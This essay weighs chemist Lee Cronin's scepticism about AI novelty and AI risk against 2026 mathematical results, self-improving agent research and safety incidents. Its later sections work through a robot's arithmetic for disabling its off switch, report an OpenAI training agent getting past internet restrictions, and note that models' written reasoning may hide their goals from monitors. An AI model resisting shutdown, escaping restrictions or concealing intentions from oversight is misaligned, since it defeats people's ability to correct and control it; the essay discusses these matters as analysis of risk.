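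In July an AI model helped to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 and concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. According to *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on Terence Tao's blog What's new, the conjecture was that a map has a polynomial inverse if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere. This condition guarantees that the map is reversible near every point. The counterexample is a map in three dimensions that meets the condition but is not reversible as a whole.

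Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the counterexample. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with proof-checking software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's Claude Fable with work leading to the map. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that a mathematician cautioned that the result did not come from a one-line prompt.

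The Jacobian result gives some support to Cronin's complaint about explanations. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, object that the AI did not explain its answer. They found simple properties that account for which terms appear in the map, but could not explain the terms' coefficients. In its working for the unit distance proof, by contrast, the model identified the complexity of certain number systems as something that might be a source of counterexamples, wrote that "Number fields deserve a closer look", and developed the idea into a proof. That is close to the procedure of theory and test that Cronin described.

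The most famous result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes a four-page announcement and a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof is strong evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together, but the unit distance disproof is the cleaner test of what a model can do alone.

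### Open-ended search

Cronin bases his idea of novelty more on evolution than on mathematical problems, which have a fixed target. He told Fridman that selection is the force that creates novelty in the universe. Some researchers have built selection into AI systems to see whether the systems keep producing improvements that nobody specified.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the modified agent runs and can still edit code, the system adds it to the archive, even when it scores worse than its parent, because a poor version may lead to a good one.

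After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test of changes to existing software, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Both the self-modification and the archive helped, since the system did better than a version in which the original agent made all the changes and a version that always built on the latest agent.

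The agents devised better editing tools, ways of handling long texts and a form of peer review, none of which Zhang and colleagues had written in advance. But the underlying language model never changed, people chose the tests, and the agents could not alter the rules for selecting parents. Selection produced useful designs within limits that people set, which falls short of the unlimited novelty that Cronin attributes to life.

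*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, removes the preset objective. Language-model agents live on a grid where they gather energy, reproduce and die, and can leave written artifacts that later agents read and build on. The researchers report cooperative norms, a division of labour and branching families of artifacts. But the agents had learned from a vast record of human societies, so it is hard to tell whether they invented these patterns or imitated them.

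### Replies open to Cronin

Cronin does not appear to have commented publicly on the mathematical results of 2026. Based on what he said in 2023, he could reply that people chose the problems. OpenAI also says that people choose the problems that matter, and Yates (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, wants people at the centre of judging which questions and answers count. But this reply is about where the purpose came from, which is the subject of Cronin's prompter argument. A human mathematician who solved the unit distance problem would still get credit for the solution, even though Erdős posed the problem.

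Cronin could also reply that the methods were in the training data, and to a large extent they were. Alon and colleagues trace the main ingredients of the unit distance proof to earlier papers, and the model had presumably learned from many of them. But human mathematicians also build on earlier papers, so if using known methods ruled out novelty, most published mathematics would not count as new either.

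Cronin's own view of time makes the difficulty worse. He holds that the universe looks determined when we look back and is open only when we look forward. Following an audit trail means looking back, and once a discovery is known, someone can nearly always trace the steps that led to it. A test applied afterwards may therefore also exclude every human discovery. Fridman pointed out that the novelty of what people generate is also hard to quantify, and Cronin answered only that many people say so.

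Applying the test fairly means asking for predictions before the result is known. The unit distance problem comes close to meeting that condition. On 16 April 2026 Bloom put it on a list of ten notable Erdős problems, partly to answer people who had seen AI solve some much easier ones and wrongly concluded that all of Erdős's problems were trivial. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, but not within a month, and most experts expected the conjecture to be true. The model's result was not what informed people had foreseen, so by that standard it passed.

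A narrower version of Cronin's claim holds up better against these results. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, an essay published on Schneier on Security before the autumn results, accepts that AI recombines ideas in novel ways but says that it has not yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework. The Riemann proof may change that judgement, but it is hard to tell whether its 17 million lines of code contain such a framework.

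Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that a language model could plausibly prove things from established premises, but that its structure prevents it from arriving at the premises themselves. His example is general relativity, for which Einstein had little data to generalize from. A preference for the simplest rule can recover the definition of a prime from 168 examples, but Zahavy thinks it could not have produced Einstein's starting assumptions. He proposes closing this gap with models that learn a consistent picture of the physical world. The 2026 proofs cannot refute his argument, because they all start from axioms that mathematicians had already accepted.

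## Could AI be dangerous without agency? The anti-gravity comparison and the rescue robot

Cronin dismisses the fear of AI for two main reasons. He thinks that nobody can describe a mechanism by which it would cause a catastrophe, and that a machine without intentions cannot turn on anyone. He gave both reasons on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023, where he explained the first by comparing AGI with anti-gravity.

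Cronin said we can give a probability for an asteroid strike because one has happened before and its mechanism is known. If an impact like the one that ended the dinosaurs happens about once in 100 million years, the chance of one in the next century is about one in a million. He then imagined someone who worries that somebody will discover anti-gravity, or "AG", and that the atmosphere will float away and everyone will die. Nobody can give a probability for that, because nobody knows a mechanism for anti-gravity, and nobody worries about it. Cronin thinks AGI is in the same position.

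One weakness of the comparison is that nobody has ever seen anti-gravity, but general intelligence exists, and Cronin agreed later in the interview that people will eventually build it in a machine. His comparison therefore works only if there is no mechanism that leads from AGI to catastrophe. Fridman suggested one, arguing that more intelligent species have come to dominate less intelligent ones and that people are likely to give useful AI systems more and more control over power grids and even weapons. Cronin answered that nobody knows where intention comes from and that there is no reason to expect people to build anything more intelligent than themselves. He could have added that all of Fridman's examples are animals, which evolved to compete for food and territory. An engineered machine might not compete in the same way.

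### No probability, or a probability of zero?

If there is no mechanism, we can conclude at most that nobody can state the probability of doom. But Cronin did state one, saying, "I think there's a 0% chance of AGI doom. Zero." He had just mentioned estimates of 95%, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, and 2%, which he thought he had seen online from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He remarked that nobody would get into a lift with a 2% chance of killing them.

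He can't hold both positions, because if no number is meaningful, zero isn't either. The lift example also weakens his argument, since most people would take the stairs if they heard that nobody had any idea whether a lift was safe.

Zero is an unusual estimate because no evidence can change it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows why:

$$P(D\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid D)\,P(D)}{P(E)}$$

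Here $P(D)$ is the probability of doom before some new evidence $E$ arrives, and $P(D\mid E)$ is the probability afterwards. If $P(D)$ is zero, $P(D\mid E)$ is also zero, whatever the evidence. Someone who started at one in a million and then saw evidence a thousand times more likely in a doomed world than in a safe one would move to about one in a thousand, while Cronin would stay at zero. Zero is an odd starting probability for someone who holds that the past does not predict the future.

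Cronin may only have meant that the risk is too small to plan for. That is a reasonable position, but he needs evidence that the risk is small, and not knowing a mechanism isn't evidence of that.

His complaint about made-up numbers has more force against people who give high estimates. Liron Shapira, his opponent in the 2024 debate, puts the chance of doom at 50% in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*. Shapira gave three reasons at a conference in June 2026, in *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*: vastly superhuman AI is coming soon, people will fail to give the first such systems the right goals, and even systems with the right goals would lead to a deadly outcome. The 50% measures how strongly Shapira believes those three claims. Unlike estimates of asteroid risk, it isn't based on a record of past cases, so someone who doubts one of the claims has no reason to adopt it.

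### Chess, nanobots, paperclips and viruses

Cronin gave Fridman some reasons to think the danger is small. He pointed out that nobody expects to beat a chess computer any more, yet nobody calls it superintelligent. The example is a good reason not to treat skill at one task as skill at everything. Fridman replied that a dangerous system only needs to be smart in the ways its task requires. The chess computer also supports Fridman's point, because it traps its opponent's king without wanting anything and would play just as well if the game had real consequences.

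Cronin's next example was Eric Drexler, an engineer who imagined tiny machines that build things atom by atom and copy themselves. Cronin said such nanobots are impossible because they couldn't get the materials or achieve the precision they would need, and that the only working molecular nanotechnology came from evolution. As a chemist, he has some authority on this. But bacteria are made of molecules and copy themselves, so the general idea was sound even if Drexler's design was not. One failed forecast about nanobots is also little evidence about AI, which needs no new chemistry.

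He was equally dismissive of the paperclip scenario, a thought experiment about a machine that keeps making paperclips until it has used up everything else. "Do the math", he said, arguing that there isn't enough energy or material. He may well be right that nobody could turn the planet into paperclips, but in the thought experiment the shortage causes the conflict. A machine that ran short of steel and electricity would compete with people for them long before it reached any physical limit.

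Fridman made a similar point without using the paperclip example. He said that as AI systems become more capable, people will give them more control, and the systems could do more damage by accident. Cronin replied, "I think that that's right", and said he fully agreed that people have to think about unintended consequences. A few minutes later he mused that he would like an AI to be in charge of all world politics, though he admitted this would sound ridiculous.

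His last example was that no virus has ended all life, because one that kills too quickly wipes out the hosts around it and dies with them. This limit depends on how quickly the virus kills. Untreated HIV kills nearly everyone it infects, but usually takes about ten years, which gives it time to spread. Cronin's point partly applies to AI, because today's systems need people to run the power stations and replace the chips, and a system that killed those people would soon stop. But a system that plans ahead, unlike a virus, might wait until it no longer needed people before killing them.

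Fridman was less worried about extinction than about a mistake that caused deep suffering for, say, 5% of the world. Few of Cronin's examples address this worry, because they mostly concern the limits on total destruction. Cronin also mocked the doomers for acting as if people had just discovered fire and now feared that the planet would burn. Although the planet didn't burn, fire has burned cities, which shows that something without intentions can still do serious harm.

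### The rescue robot and the clock

Cronin and Shapira argued about intentions on Doom Debates in October 2024. The published chapter list shows about five minutes on "Agency and Intent" and six and a half on "RescueBot's Intent vs. a Clock's", but it doesn't include what either of them said. The comparison between the robot and the clock is still useful.

A clock moves its hands in the same way whatever happens around it. If someone holds the minute hand still, the clock doesn't look for another way to show the time. Now suppose a robot has the task of bringing a child out of a burning building. It changes its movements as needed to get the child out. If the door is blocked, it tries the window, and if the stairs collapse, it looks for a ladder.

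The prompter argument applies equally to both machines, since people built the clock to tell the time and the robot to save lives. On Cronin's view, neither has any intention of its own. But the robot could do far more harm. It would treat a firefighter standing in the doorway as another obstacle unless its builders had designed it not to.

The standard reply to Cronin starts from this difference. Connor Leahy, then head of the AI company Conjecture, discussed it on the podcast Clearer Thinking in June 2023. The host had raised the common objection that people could just turn a dangerous AI off. Leahy imagined a robot with general intelligence whose owner tells it to fetch coffee as fast as possible. The robot can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stop them.

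A little arithmetic shows that this reason involves no fear of death. Let $p$ be the chance that the robot gets the coffee if it keeps running, $q$ the chance that someone switches it off on the way, and $c$ the small loss from stopping to disable the switch. The robot chooses whichever action gives the better chance of coffee:

- If it leaves the switch alone, the chance is $(1-q)p$.
- If it disables the switch, the chance is $p-c$.

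Disabling the switch raises the chance of coffee whenever $c$ is less than $qp$. With $p=0.95$, $q=0.2$ and $c=0.01$, the chance is 0.76 if the robot leaves the switch alone and 0.94 if it disables it. The calculation includes no term for will or feeling.

The obvious remedy is to give the robot credit for letting people switch it off. If the credit equals the robot's chance of success, 0.95, leaving the switch alone scores 0.95 and beats disabling it. If the credit is higher, the robot does best by getting somebody to switch it off, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. The builders therefore have to set the credit correctly, and they may not know the correct value for a task vaguer than fetching coffee.

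Leahy went further and argued that a very intelligent system with almost any goal would by default disempower anyone in its way, because energy and knowledge are useful for whatever it is trying to do. People who study AI risk call this instrumental convergence. Shapira explains it with paperclips in *Why I'm Scared GPT-9 Will Murder Me*. The coffee example shows that a machine could have a reason to resist, but not that it would have the power to succeed, or that real AI systems choose their actions by such a calculation. A language model doesn't calculate $(1-q)p$ before it generates a token. Experiments can test whether its training has taught it to get around obstacles anyway.

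### Evidence from 2026

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by itself. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip explains that researchers time human experts on a range of tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success depends on the time people need. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less, which made it hard to measure the newest models.

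In March 2025 the best public model had a horizon of about an hour, and METR estimated that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate they would more than triple in a year. Most of the tasks involve software. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* questions whether the results show that AI will soon replace knowledge workers in general.

These results show that a person can now give a model a goal and let it choose the steps for a job that would take an expert an hour or more. They are not evidence either way on whether the model has purposes of its own, because METR sets the tasks. Cronin could still call such a model a tool, but its user no longer sees or approves most of what it does.

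According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), models that run for a long time can solve hard, open-ended problems, but their persistence also gives them more chances to take unwanted actions. When a few OpenAI staff used one of these models internally, it failed in new ways that the usual tests had not caught, and the company paused access to it.

A more serious case followed in September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. It also reports that OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* adds that this was the company's second pause in three months.

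The agent behaved more like the rescue robot than like the clock, because it found a way past a barrier its developers had set up. That doesn't mean it wanted to be free, since training that rewards a model for finishing hard tasks could also teach it to treat a restriction as another problem to solve. OpenAI was also able to stop the training, as people who say "we'll turn it off" would expect.

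Finding out what such a model was trying to do is harder. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the company's response to an earlier incident, in August. OpenAI monitors the reasoning its models write out before they act, but research at Anthropic and elsewhere has shown that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their true intentions in this reasoning. His statement assumes that models have intentions, which Cronin denies. The company's new safeguards don't depend on who is right, because they react to what a model does. Automated tools raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and if staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the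 run.

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and Cronin could take that as support for his view. If models are safe because they have no intentions, they will stay safe however capable they become. But they may be safe only because they can't yet do enough to cause a catastrophe, in which case their growing time horizons are a reason to keep checking.

### The risks Cronin accepts and his views on regulation

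Cronin's worries about AI are mostly about what people will do with it. He told Fridman that he wanted to go on the record about fake data and fake users: "I want authentic people, authentic data." He also worried about manipulation. In an interview with ChemistryViews, he said he didn't really understand the "fear hype" but warned scientists that AI can generate false data, false models and false conclusions. He accepts that people can use AI maliciously, and thinks someone could engineer a dangerous virus, for example, but he expects that others would see it coming and be able to respond.

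In one of Cronin's own examples, a chatbot with no goal could cause a laboratory fire even though the chemist using it means no harm. On The Jim Rutt Show's *Lee Cronin on Automating Chemistry*, he discussed people who hope to program chemical robots with ChatGPT. He said that a chatbot makes things up, and that a chemical reaction has three possible outcomes: the right molecule, nothing, or a fire. He wants chemists to use a standard programming language whose code they can check mathematically before a robot runs it, much as aircraft makers check their control software.

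This makes his bluntest statements about regulation hard to defend. He told Fridman that "the whole regulation of AI is nonsensical" and asked why anyone would regulate Excel. In *Artificial intelligence doesn't yet exist*, an essay for the Royal Society of Edinburgh, Cronin (2023) wrote that it is wrong to call AI dangerous and that he could not see why anyone needs ethical approval "to do matrix multiplication". A language model's calculations do consist largely of multiplying tables of numbers. But the same essay praises AI for detecting skin cancer and driving cars, and people have good reason to test the calculations that steer a car.

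He also agreed with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who compared regulating AI to regulating jet engines before they were invented. He thought some people were using the fear of doom to push for regulation that would stop humans from generating knowledge, which he believes has consistently made life better. When Fridman called the potential scale of AI's impact nerve-wracking, Cronin answered that the big companies want people to think that. His "pet theory" was that they talk about future dangers to distract from the harm social media has already done to teenagers.

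Yet in the same interview he said he was happy to be regulated on the systems he builds himself, and he cited the consensus against chemical and biological weapons as an example for the AI world. These remarks are consistent with his objections if he opposes rules on the technology but accepts rules on its uses. For example, anyone can use a spreadsheet without a licence, but using one to falsify a company's accounts is illegal. Rules on the uses of AI could cover fake users, weapons and unsafe chemistry.

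They would not have covered what happened at OpenAI in September. The agent got past its restrictions during training, before anyone had put it to use.
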